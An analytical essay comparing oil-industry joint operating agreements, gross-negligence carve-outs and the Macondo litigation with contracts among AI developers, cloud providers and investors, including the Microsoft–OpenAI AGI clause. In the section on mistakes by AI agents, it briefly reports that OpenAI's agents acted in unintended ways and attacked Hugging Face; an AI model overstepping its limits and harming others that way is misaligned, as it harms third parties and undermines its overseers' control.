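
### Microsoft and OpenAI go their own ways

Microsoft and OpenAI have gradually given each other more freedom to work independently. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that their earlier contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The contract also let OpenAI's board alone declare that AGI had arrived. After that declaration, Microsoft could keep using the existing models but might lose access to later ones.

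OpenAI and Microsoft needed a workable definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is open to dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This measures a model's commercial value, and a model could become dangerous long before it met the threshold.

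In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract. Under the terms they published jointly, Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI has declared AGI, its models are subject to thresholds on computing power. The announcement described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no figures and did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one.

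OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies. Any that were APIs, which let customers' own software use a model, had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but the others could run anywhere. OpenAI also gained the right to release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, if the models "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish these criteria, which may exclude models that are too dangerous, or models so capable that giving them away would have undercut Microsoft's exclusive licence.

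OpenAI would still declare AGI, but the new independent panel would have to verify the declaration. The panel's decision would affect payments and access to research as well as exclusivity.

Much of this changed again within months. In February 2026, Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI responded that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive and that the definition of AGI had not changed. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms that ended the exclusivity.

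| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | APIs only on Azure until AGI, except to American national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally appear first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
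| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's property to build AGI | Thresholds on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude from the new payment terms that the AGI clause is gone. They are clearly right about the payments, and the licence is now non-exclusive, so reaching AGI can no longer end exclusivity. But the April announcement does not mention AGI, so the panel could still help decide when Microsoft loses access to research methods.

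The AGI clause was mainly about money, but the original version also gave OpenAI's board a way to keep its most powerful future models from Microsoft. The October 2025 terms largely removed that power by extending Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what those guardrails were or who would judge them. The April summary mentions no safety condition on the licence, although the full contract may contain one.

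Nothing the companies have published requires Microsoft to offer OpenAI a share in its own AGI project, or to indemnify OpenAI if that project causes harm. Microsoft could also earn money from work it took no part in, whereas an oil company that stays out of a well receives nothing from it until the others have recovered their costs several times over. In February, Microsoft and OpenAI said their revenue-sharing arrangement had always included OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. This gives Microsoft less financial reason to object if OpenAI releases a model through someone else.

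### Harm that spreads

Drilling without a partner works best when a failure at one well doesn't affect the others. If a conventional well is dry, the companies that drilled it lose their money, and the other wells keep operating as before.

Shale wells are less separate, because fracturing the rock around one can damage a neighbouring well. The neighbouring well's owners sometimes fill it with water until the work is over to protect it. The AIPN's 2014 form reflects this. Under one of its two options, partners cannot act alone to carry out pilot projects, or to develop or produce oil from a drilling site that the group has approved for several wells. Oil companies therefore already restrict independent work when it could affect a shared project.

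For AI partners, funding a training run is more like drilling a conventional well. If Investor declines to fund a $100 million run and the model proves useless, Developer and Cloud can bear the whole loss. If the model succeeds, they can take the first $45 million of Investor's share of the revenue. The same arrangement would suit a new data centre or a product built on a model that all three partners already consider safe.

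Releasing a dangerous model is different because the partners who choose to take the risk cannot confine it to themselves. Criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, harming people who never agreed to the release. Investor's stake may also lose value, and Cloud may lose customers who no longer trust the partnership. An indemnity could repay some of those losses, but it could not undo the attack or recall weights that people had already downloaded.

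The premium would also create the wrong incentive. In oil, a high premium discourages companies from waiting for others to take the risk. In AI, it would charge Cloud for refusing a release it thought unsafe, and Cloud might join just to avoid the charge. An optional AIPN provision waives the premium if the outcome proves that the refusing party had good reasons. That can work for a dispute about how deep to drill. But if a disaster proved Cloud right about a model, Cloud would probably not want to buy back in, so the waiver would not help it.

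### The unilateralist's curse

The more companies that can release a model alone, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly decide to do so. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can arise even when every company is careful and well-meaning, because the one most optimistic about the risk decides what happens.

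Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of *n* companies has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 10%, that chance is 10% with one company, 27% with three, and 41% with five.

Real partners would probably make many of the same mistakes because they would read the same test results. If all five always made the same error, the chance of release would stay at 10%, so the true chance should usually lie between 10% and 41%. Separate tests by each partner would make their errors more independent, which would be dangerous if any partner could release the model alone but very useful if they had to agree.

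Giving every company a veto creates the opposite problem. If a release would be beneficial and each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41%. A company could also block a beneficial release out of self-interest. A right to go ahead alone protects the other companies from both kinds of veto, as it did when Ngatoro found oil after its partners had voted against looking for it.

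Which mistake matters more depends on how often models are dangerous and how much harm the dangerous ones do. Suppose one model in fifty is dangerous. With five companies and the same error rates, vetoes would block 41% of safe models, while a right to go alone would let through 41% of dangerous ones. Because there are forty-nine safe models for every dangerous one, vetoes would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than forty-nine times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That seems unlikely for a slightly unreliable chatbot but is easy to believe for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, especially since partners can reconsider a blocked release a month later.

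Partners could also choose a rule between these extremes, under which three of the five companies must approve a release and none can go ahead alone. If the companies' errors were independent, the chance of either mistake would fall below 1%. The rule would have to give each company one vote, whatever its participating interest.

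## How partners share losses among themselves

If a well blows out because the operator made an ordinary mistake, all the co-owners share the loss in proportion to their participating interests. In the imaginary partnership, a $10 billion loss would cost Developer $6 billion, Cloud $2.5 billion and Investor $1.5 billion, even if only Developer's staff had been careless.

Cloud and Investor could not sue Developer to recover their $4 billion, because JOAs normally contain an exculpation clause, which frees the operator from liability to its partners for ordinary mistakes. The clause has an exception, or carve-out, for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If Cloud and Investor proved either, Developer might have to bear the whole $10 billion. Partners facing a large bill therefore have a strong reason to accuse the operator of gross negligence.

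### How far the protection reaches

*Don't Get Stuck with the Check When It's Not Your Dinner* (Pugh, Flanagan and Grauberger, 2008) describes the 1982 AAPL clause as the one that seems to appear most often in court cases. Later editions kept the same two exceptions but changed what the protection covers.

| Edition of the AAPL form | What the operator's protection covers | When the operator loses it |
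|---|---|---|
| Original | "All such operations" | Gross negligence or breach of the agreement |
| 1977 and 1982 | "All such operations" | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| 1989 | "Its activities under this agreement" | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| 2015 | Losses from "authorized or approved operations" | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Several Texas appeals courts read the 1982 wording narrowly, as protecting an operator that drilled badly but not one that broke some other promise in the contract. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1992 and applied the protection to anything the company did as operator.

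In *Reeder v. Wood County Energy, LLC* (Wainwright, 2012), the Texas Supreme Court considered the 1989 wording in a dispute over an oil field in Wood County. Wendell Reeder operated wells that needed expensive tests and repairs. Except in an emergency, he could not start a project costing more than $5,000 without the other owners' consent, and his partners refused to pay. Reeder testified that he spent $154,000 of his own money before he ran out. Production stopped in 2006, the leases ended, and a jury found that he had breached his duty as operator.

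The Supreme Court held that "activities" was broader than "operations", so the clause also covered claims for breach of contract. The other owners therefore had to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and because the court found no evidence of either, Reeder owed them nothing.

That was a fair result for Reeder, whose partners had refused to pay for the repairs they later blamed him for not making, but the ruling's wider effect is less attractive. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the court did not define "activities". Read broadly, the ruling might even require partners to prove gross negligence to recover money the operator owed them under the contract's accounting rules. The 2015 wording, reproduced in *Exhibit "D" to the Model Form Operating Agreement* (Fadul, 2016), gives partners a better argument against this reading because it ties the protection to approved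 operations.

The most important promises between AI partners may be ones that have little to do with running the model, such as a promise to share safety test results. Suppose Developer makes that promise to Cloud but forgets to send one result, and Cloud releases a model it would otherwise have blocked. Cloud could sue for the broken promise under the narrow reading of the 1982 form, but under the 1989 form it would probably have to prove that forgetting was gross negligence. AI partners should therefore exclude the duties to share test results and report incidents from any exculpation clause.

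### Whose conduct counts

A company acts through thousands of people, so a JOA also has to settle whose gross negligence counts as the operator's. The AIPN's 2012 form has an option to count only the conduct of "Senior Supervisory Personnel". Mondaq's *This Is Not Another Article About Macondo* explains that lawyers devised this test to separate the "hands" who push buttons and pull levers from the "minds" who make management decisions. People who analyse data and tell the crew what to do fall in between.

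When a senior manager is grossly negligent, the AIPN option makes the operator solely liable for some losses. King & Spalding report that this extra liability excludes environmental loss and consequential loss, meaning indirect losses such as lost profits. The drafters spent many hours debating the operator's liability after the 2010 Macondo blowout, but made no extreme changes.

The exclusions matter a great deal in a large spill. Suppose the $10 billion loss is $2 billion in damaged equipment and $8 billion in environmental damage.

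| Cause and contract terms | Developer | Cloud | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Gross negligence by a junior employee, AIPN option | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Gross negligence by a senior manager, AIPN option | $6.8 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Gross negligence, carve-out without these limits | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

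Under the AIPN option, proving that a senior manager was grossly negligent moves only $800 million from the partners to Developer. In AI, the closest equivalent of environmental damage is harm to the public, such as when criminals use a model to shut down hospitals. If AI partners applied the exclusion for environmental damage to public harm, the carve-out would have almost no effect in the cases that matter most.

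### Does sharing losses make the operator careless?

An operator that pays only 60% of the damage may take too few precautions, depending on who pays for them.

Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss from an accident, and *d* the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of that accident. For the partners as a group, the precaution is worth taking if *c* is less than *d·L*. If *d* is 1 percentage point and *L* is $10 billion, any precaution costing less than $100 million is worth taking.

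Let *s* be the operator's share. If the partners share both the cost and the loss, the operator pays *s·c* and avoids an expected loss of *s·d·L*. The *s* cancels out, so the operator makes the same choice as the group would. This is the best economic argument for the exculpation clause. If the partners pay for 40% of the safety equipment, the operator has no financial reason to skimp on it just because they also bear 40% of the damage.

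The argument fails if the operator alone pays for the precaution. The operator then takes it only if the cost *c* is less than *s·d·L*, which is $60 million when the operator's share *s* is 60%. It skips precautions that cost between $60 million and $100 million, although they are worth taking.

| Who pays for the precaution | Who bears the loss | Developer acts if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
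| All partners | All partners | $100 million |
| Developer | All partners | $60 million |
| Developer | Developer | $100 million |
| All partners | Developer | $167 million |

The last row shows that a carve-out can also make an operator too cautious. If Developer expected to bear the whole loss but could charge its partners 40% of the cost of every precaution, it would spend up to $167 million of the partnership's money to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Limiting the carve-out to gross negligence reduces this problem, because skipping an extravagant precaution is rarely grossly negligent.

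Delaying a model's release is also a precaution, and most of its cost is lost sales. In a true JOA, those sales would belong to all the partners, so each would bear its share of the cost. Current AI deals seem closer to the second row, because the developer loses its sales and still owes its minimum payments.

If a delay costs Developer $10 million a day, waiting a week for more testing costs it $70 million. If that testing lowered the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 1 percentage point, it would save the partners $100 million on average, but Developer's share would be only $60 million, so Developer would release the model on time. If Cloud and Investor paid 40% of the cost of waiting, Developer's part would fall to $42 million and it would wait.

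The share of a catastrophe's losses that a real developer would bear is very uncertain. It could be close to 100% if nobody else had to pay, or far below 60% if the developer went bankrupt first. Even so, partners who copied the exculpation clause without also sharing the cost of precautions would lose the main reason for having it. The calculations also count only losses that the partners pay. A developer that ignored harm to everyone else would take too few precautions under any of these arrangements.

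### The Macondo partners

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig that was drilling it. Of the 126 people on board, 11 died and at least 17 suffered serious injuries. The resulting oil spill was the largest in American waters. About 3.19 million barrels entered the sea before engineers capped the well on 15 July, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015).

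BP operated the well and held 65% of it, Anadarko held 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of a Japanese oil company, held 10%. Their contract, which is public as part of BP's *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009), required them to share losses beyond the joint insurance in proportion to their interests. The exception was that a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct was "solely responsible" for the resulting liability. This exception did not require senior personnel to be at fault and did not exclude environmental damage. But no party could recover lost profits or other indirect losses from another, even in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

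The contract did not include gross negligence in its long list of defined terms. It was unusually clear, however, that the operator never had to carry out work it reasonably believed to be unsafe. An AI contract could copy that rule to protect a developer that opposed a release.

Anadarko began to contest its share within two months. On 18 June 2010 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, blamed the disaster on BP's "reckless decisions and actions", according to CNNMoney's *BP Anadarko* (2010). He said BP's conduct probably amounted to gross negligence or wilful misconduct and so affected what the partners owed under the contract. BP billed both partners for the response, and both initially refused to pay. By October 2011 BP had invoiced Anadarko for $6.1 billion, and Anadarko had sued BP, according to Claims Journal's *BP Gets $4 Billion from Anadarko for Oil Spill Costs* (2011).

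In June 2011 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held that the partners' contract required binding arbitration, unless BP had given up that right by its conduct in the lawsuit (*Order*, 2011). Arbitrators hear such cases in private, so the partners might never have had a public ruling on the question, and other oil companies might have learned little from the decision.

MOEX settled first, agreeing on 20 May 2011 to pay BP $1.065 billion (Dittrick, 2011, *BP, Mitsui reach $1 billion settlement for oil spill*). Anadarko settled on 17 October for $4 billion. According to BP (2011), Anadarko also gave up its 25% of the lease and dropped its allegations of gross negligence. In return, BP promised to indemnify it against certain claims, but not against fines or punitive damages. Anadarko could also receive up to $1 billion if BP recovered enough from insurers and other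 companies. Neither company admitted liability.

MOEX and Anadarko made the same argument but settled at different rates. For each percentage point of its interest, MOEX paid about $107 million and Anadarko paid $160 million. At MOEX's rate, Anadarko would have paid about $2.7 billion. Some of the difference may reflect the terms of the two settlements, which also differed, and Anadarko settled five months later.

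The Christian Science Monitor's *BP settlement* put BP's provisions for the disaster at up to $42 billion. A quarter of that is $10.5 billion, which is consistent with the report in Fox Business' *BP and Anadarko Agree $4B Oil Spill Settlement* that Anadarko paid less than half of what a court might have ordered. If Anadarko expected to owe $10.5 billion after losing and nothing after winning, a $4 billion settlement was fair at a 38% chance of losing. If it expected a loss to mean paying the $6.1 billion invoice instead, the settlement was fair at a 66% chance. These percentages are rough because they exclude legal costs, the lost share of the lease and the value of BP's indemnity, but they suggest that the outcome was very uncertain.

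BP's partners paid about $5.1 billion between them. That left BP with about 88% of the $42 billion cost instead of 65%, before it recovered anything from contractors and insurers. The mere possibility of proving gross negligence moved about $9.6 billion from the non-operators to the operator.

In August 2011, the court held as a matter of law that Anadarko had not been negligent over the blowout or the spill. Less than two months later, Anadarko still paid $4 billion to settle. The ruling had not freed it from BP's bill, because a JOA makes partners share losses whether or not they are at fault. A cloud company that agreed to similar terms with an AI developer could also owe billions for a model release it had no part in approving.

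### The ruling against BP

In September 2014, nearly three years after Anadarko settled, Judge Carl Barbier found that BP had caused the spill through gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He divided the fault among BP (67%), the rig's owner Transocean (30%) and the cementing contractor Halliburton (3%), according to Courthouse News. BP asked him to amend the findings or hold a new trial, and he refused that November (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

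Barbier was applying the Clean Water Act, a pollution law that sets higher penalties for gross negligence. Arbitrators interpreting the partners' contract could have defined gross negligence differently, so his ruling does not show that Anadarko should have refused to settle.

The partners could also have disagreed about how much of the cost BP had to bear alone. The contract made BP solely responsible for liability "resulting from" its own gross negligence. If that meant the whole cost of the blowout, Anadarko owed nothing. But if it meant only 67% of the cost, in line with BP's share of the fault, the partners might still have had to share the other 33%. On a total cost of $42 billion, Anadarko's quarter of that remainder would have been about $3.5 billion, not much less than it actually paid. No court or arbitrator ever had to choose between these readings.

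The same dispute could easily arise in AI. Developer might release a dangerous model through gross negligence, and Cloud might fail, through ordinary carelessness, to notice that criminals are using it. AI partners should decide in advance whether the carve-out covers the whole loss or only the share proportionate to Developer's fault.

### What gross negligence means

At the Macondo trial, the government argued that gross negligence is an extreme departure from the care the situation requires, whatever the company was thinking. BP argued that it means recklessness, which involves the company's attitude to the risk. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) preferred the government's definition but found that BP had also been reckless, so BP would have lost under either definition.

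Texas courts require more. Under *Reeder*, the operator must have known of the danger and acted as if it did not care, and the court judges this from what the operator knew at the time. Pugh and colleagues add that the operator must have known of an extreme risk of serious harm, beyond the ordinary consequences of a broken contract. English law has no fixed definition of gross negligence, but a 1997 judgment treated it as including serious indifference to an obvious risk, even if the company did not recognize that risk.

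These definitions could lead to different outcomes in an AI case. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but no manager reads the report and Developer releases the model. Ignoring such a report is probably an extreme departure from proper care, so Developer would lose under the government's definition. It might well win under the Texas test, because its managers did not know of the danger. An English court would probably ask whether the danger was obvious. If the managers read the report, understood it and released the model anyway, Developer would probably lose under all three.

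A test based on actual knowledge also gives managers a reason to avoid learning too much. AI partners could reduce this problem by treating managers as knowing whatever is in the safety reports the contract requires them to read.

Under another principle in Barbier's ruling, the required care rises with the danger. He cited an 1822 example from Justice Story, in which leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but doing the same with a bag of jewels is gross negligence. BP had to be especially careful because the well was in deep water and drilled into rock at high pressure and temperature. By the same reasoning, skipping one test might be an ordinary mistake for a weak chatbot but gross negligence for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

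### A developer's own safety rules

Because there are so few frontier developers to compare, a court might look to a developer's published safety rules for a standard of conduct. Those rules show which risks the company had identified and what it thought a careful company should do about them.

Microsoft has promised to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. If its executives broke that promise just to meet a deadline, its partners would have a strong argument that this was gross negligence. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

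Not every breach of a developer's published safety rules would be gross negligence. A developer might publish a safety report a week late or run a slightly different test from the one it promised. Under *Reeder*, an act in Texas is not grossly negligent if it is merely careless or not unusually risky. A developer may also breach a rule that is stricter than any reasonable partner would require. If every breach counted as gross negligence, developers would have good reason to publish weaker rules or none.

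Developers can also change their rules. A developer that could not pass its own test might drop the test a few days before the release and still comply with the remaining rules. Partners could prevent this by attaching a specific version of the rules to their contract and requiring unanimous consent to weaken it.

It would be better still to list the most serious failures, because a list would be much easier to apply after a disaster than the term "gross negligence". The partners could agree that Developer loses its protection if it knowingly releases a model without a required test, ignores a test result above an agreed danger threshold, or conceals a result from them. The agreement would still need to cover equally serious failures that nobody had thought to list.

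### Mistakes by AI agents

A senior-personnel test works badly when software makes the decisions. AI agents can already act in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. An agent is not a senior manager, or even an employee, so under a literal reading of the test its conduct would never count, however dangerous. A company could then reduce its liability by giving agents work that managers used to do.

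Companies faced broader liability under pollution law after Macondo. JD Supra's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* reports that the court held BP liable under the Clean Water Act for its employees' gross negligence, even if the company had not authorised their acts. That rule would have to be extended to cover an AI agent, but a company could not avoid liability under it by showing that no senior manager was involved.

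Partners who want to keep a senior-personnel test could sensibly apply it to the people who gave the agent its powers. If a manager let an agent release models without human approval, and nobody monitored it, the manager's decision might be grossly negligent even if the agent's particular mistake was a surprise. The contract could require Developer to name a senior person responsible for each group of agents that can affect a release, and treat that person's decisions about permissions and monitoring as Developer's own.

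This would not solve every case. An agent might analyse thousands of test results and recommend a release, which a manager then approves in a few seconds. Like the data analysts on an oil rig, the agent falls between the hands and the minds. If the agent misreads the results, the manager may not know about the danger and so may pass the Texas test. To prevent this, the partners could require a person to read the most important results before approving a release, and count a failure to do so against Developer.

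### Caps and indemnities in AI contracts

AI companies mostly deal with each other and their customers as buyers and sellers, so they divide losses through caps and indemnities rather than ownership shares. Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, with exceptions that vary by contract. They also commonly exclude indirect losses.

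A cap can leave the customer with nearly all of a large loss. If a hospital pays $2 million a year for a model that causes it $50 million in damage, a cap set at one year's fees limits its claim to $2 million, and it bears the other $48 million. The partners in a JOA would divide the same $50 million into $30 million, $12.5 million and $7.5 million. An exception for gross negligence could remove the cap, which would give the hospital the same reason to accuse its supplier of gross negligence that Anadarko had to accuse BP.

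In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. These promises can be valuable, but they cover a fairly familiar risk and would not help a customer whose model had been used in a cyberattack.

Published accounts of Anthropic's deals with its cloud partners concentrate on shares and spending commitments. It is unclear who would indemnify whom if a model caused a catastrophe. The partners could adapt the "knock-for-knock" arrangement from offshore drilling contracts. Under this arrangement, as Kangisser and Grewal (2026) explain in *When “Skin in the Game” Meets Uninsurable Risk*, each company pays for injuries to its own people and damage to its own property, whoever caused them. The operator usually also indemnifies its contractors for blowouts and major spills.

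On that pattern, Developer would indemnify Cloud for harm the model causes, since Cloud is paid to run it, much as a drilling contractor is paid to drill. This makes sense where Cloud only rents out machines, but less sense where Cloud runs the model and monitors for misuse, as AWS does on Bedrock, because the indemnity would weaken its incentive to monitor carefully. In that case, Cloud should bear at least the losses caused by its failure to follow the agreed monitoring rules.

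### The insurance objection

Since the Macondo blowout and the fall in oil prices in 2014, operators have increasingly made contractors liable for losses caused by the contractors' own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Kangisser and Grewal, lawyers at Haynes Boone, think this is a mistake. Standard insurance policies usually exclude wilful misconduct and may exclude gross negligence, so a contractor can face an uninsured claim worth far more than its contract. They also warn that the uncertain meaning of the terms leads to expensive disputes, and that people who fear liability may report fewer incidents.

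The warning about reporting is especially relevant to AI, where partners need to hear about dangerous behaviour early. A developer that expected its incident reports to be used as evidence of gross negligence might write fewer of them. Partners could agree that prompt reporting counts in the developer's favour, and that the developer loses the clause's protection if it conceals an incident.

*This Is Not Another Article About Macondo* argues for removing the carve-out from JOAs entirely, because operators earn nothing extra for the job. It says non-operators should trust the operator, monitor it through the operating committee and dismiss it if they are unhappy. This is reasonable where the partners share the cost of precautions, because the operator's incentives are then roughly right without a carve-out. The argument is much weaker for an AI developer that alone pays for delays, profits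 from selling the model and would be very hard to replace.

A vague carve-out for gross negligence can create a large uninsured risk without adding much care. The usual reply to the insurance objection is that a carve-out preserves care because the operator must pay from its own funds, but in practice the operator cannot be certain that it will have to pay. In the example where Developer bears the cost of a delay alone, it would spend up to $60 million on the precaution without a carve-out, and up to the full $100 million if it were certain to bear the whole loss after skipping the precaution. If it thought its partners had only a 25% chance of proving gross negligence, it would expect to bear 70% of the loss and would spend up to $70 million.

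Kangisser and Grewal suggest a compromise, with clear definitions limited to senior personnel and a cap on the extra liability. With a $1 billion cap, Developer would pay at most $7 billion of the $10 billion loss. Even if its partners were certain to prove gross negligence, it would again spend at most $70 million on the precaution. The cap makes the risk easier to insure or absorb, but would remove three-quarters of the extra care an unlimited carve-out could provide. Sharing the cost of the delay would give Developer the right incentive without any extra liability, so AI partners should probably try that first and keep the carve-out for deliberate or extreme failures.

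## Which partners the law holds liable to outsiders

A JOA binds only the companies that sign it. A fisherman who loses a season to an oil spill never agreed that Investor would bear only 15% of the damage, and neither did a patient whose hospital closed because criminals used Developer's model to attack it. Legislation and court decisions determine whom these people can sue. The partners' contract matters afterwards, when a partner that has paid a claim tries to recover some of the money from the others.

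### Responsible parties offshore

The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* contains the main American rules on who pays for oil spills. Each "responsible party" owes the cost of removing the oil and damages for losses such as spoiled property, lost taxes and lost profits. A hotel can claim for guests it lost because of an oily beach, even if no oil touched the hotel. For an offshore well, the responsible party is whoever holds the lease, whether or not it operates the well. If Developer, Cloud and Investor held an offshore lease together, all three would be responsible parties.

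Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and courts generally treat the liability as joint and several. A responsible party has a defence if a third party was the sole cause of the spill, but usually not if the third party's act was connected with a contract between them. Investor would therefore struggle to use this defence by blaming Developer, because a JOA is a contract. A responsible party also loses the defence if it knows of a spill and fails to report it as the law requires.

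The Act limits a responsible party's liability for damages, but not for the cost of removing the oil. In 2023 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised the limit for offshore wells from about $137.7 million to $167.8 million (*Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability*). The bureau's list of *Published Rules* includes no later change.

The liability limit does not apply if the spill was caused by gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. The conduct of the responsible party's employees, agents and contractors counts as well as its own. A passive leaseholder could therefore lose the limit's protection if its drilling contractor caused a spill by breaking one safety rule.

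Suppose a spill from the three partners' well costs $2 billion to remove and causes $3 billion in damages. The limit would hold claimants' recovery to about $2.17 billion. Without it, they could recover the full $5 billion and demand all of it from Investor. Investor's share under the JOA would be $750 million, so Investor would have to recover the other $4.25 billion from Developer and Cloud.

Partners may agree to indemnify one another for these claims, but the Act does not let them transfer the liability itself. Even with an indemnity from Developer, Investor would have to pay claimants and then seek reimbursement from Developer, which might no longer be able to pay.

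Lenders are less exposed to liability because the Act's definition of an "owner or operator" excludes a lender that holds an interest mainly as security and takes no part in management. The lender can monitor the borrower, give it financial advice and hold a right of control that it never uses without losing this protection. It becomes an owner or operator if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance. An AI law with the same exclusion could treat Amazon's loans to Anthropic differently from a direct share in a model.

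### A co-owner that did not operate

Anadarko owned 25% of the Macondo well but did not operate it. It settled with BP, and a court held that Anadarko was not negligent. The government still sought civil penalties from Anadarko under the Clean Water Act, which applies to the "owner, operator, or person in charge" of a facility that discharges oil.

Anadarko and BP accepted that they owned the well but argued that the discharge had come from Transocean's equipment, because the oil flowed through the pipe connecting the well to the rig before it reached the sea. In June 2014 a federal appeals court rejected this argument (Benavides, 2014, *In re Deepwater Horizon*). The judges held that a discharge occurs where oil escapes from controlled confinement, which had happened in the well when its cement failed.

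The owners were still liable even though Transocean's blowout preventer should have stopped the flow. The judges held that another company's fault could reduce a penalty but not remove the liability. Anadarko asked for a rehearing, and in November the same court, the Fifth Circuit (2014), explained in a further opinion why the company's arguments had not changed the result.

The size of the penalty depended heavily on fault. The appeals court cited an earlier case in which a judge had found a company liable but fined it only $1 because nobody had shown that it was at fault. For an ordinary spill, the maximum was $1,000 a barrel before adjustment for inflation, or $3.19 billion for the 3.19 million barrels that entered the sea. In 2015 Judge Barbier set Anadarko's penalty at $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. MOEX, the passive owner of another 10%, had already settled for tens of millions of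 dollars. Davis Wright Tremaine's *One Step Closer... Fifth Circuit Affirms BP Loss on CWA Liability* (2014) described that settlement as the largest civil penalty under the Act until Transocean agreed to pay $1 billion.

A similar AI law could make every co-owner of a model liable for a penalty, with each co-owner's conduct affecting only the amount. That would give passive partners a reason to watch the operator without treating them as if they had caused the accident.

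But such a law would reach few of today's AI investors. Anadarko held its share of the lease directly, whereas Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, not in its model. A shareholder can normally lose only what it invested. A victim with a claim against Anthropic would therefore need separate grounds to sue Amazon, such as Amazon's own conduct in running Claude on Bedrock.

### What BP's indemnity covered

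BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon rig from Transocean under a 1998 contract that made Transocean pay for pollution that started at or above the surface from fluids in its control, such as fuel, and BP pay for pollution from below. Each company had to pay even if the other had been grossly negligent. After the blowout, BP argued that the courts should not enforce a promise to protect a grossly negligent contractor.

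In *Order and Reasons* (2012), Judge Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled mostly for Transocean. He distinguished an indemnity, which leaves the victim's claim intact and changes only who finally pays, from a release, in which one party gives up its right to sue the other. Courts applying maritime law do not enforce a release for gross negligence because it would leave the injured party without compensation. Barbier also considered that the two companies had roughly equal bargaining power and that each had accepted some of the risk.

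| Transocean's liability | Could it pass the cost to BP? |
|---|---|
| Compensation for harm from ordinary or gross negligence | Yes |
| Punitive damages | No |
| Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act | No |
| Intentional or wilful misconduct worse than gross negligence | No, as Transocean accepted |
| Harm after a breach of its most basic duties under the contract | Left undecided |

Barbier excluded punitive damages and civil penalties from BP's indemnity for Transocean because their main purpose is to punish and deter. If Transocean could pass its fine on to BP, the fine would not deter Transocean, and BP would pay an amount that a court had set for Transocean. Five days later, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2012) applied the same limit to BP's indemnity for Halliburton.

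BP also did not have to fund Transocean's defence while the claims were pending, and Transocean could not recover what it spent on proving its right to the indemnity. A small AI company with a good indemnity could still run out of cash during several years of litigation. Partners could prevent this by requiring whoever gives the indemnity to pay defence costs as they arise.

Cloud could sensibly ask Developer for an indemnity against victims' claims, but it should not assume the indemnity would cover a regulator's fine. Under Barbier's reasoning, Cloud itself should pay a fine meant to make it monitor its service properly. Other courts may disagree, because he found no controlling decision on gross negligence and was applying maritime law.

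### Who must publish and report

Most new laws on frontier AI tell companies what to publish, test or report. A government can fine a company that disobeys, but the fine does not compensate anyone the company's model has harmed. The definitions in these laws determine which company answers to the regulator, and that may not be the company victims can sue.

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. Providers must document their models. For the most capable ones, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

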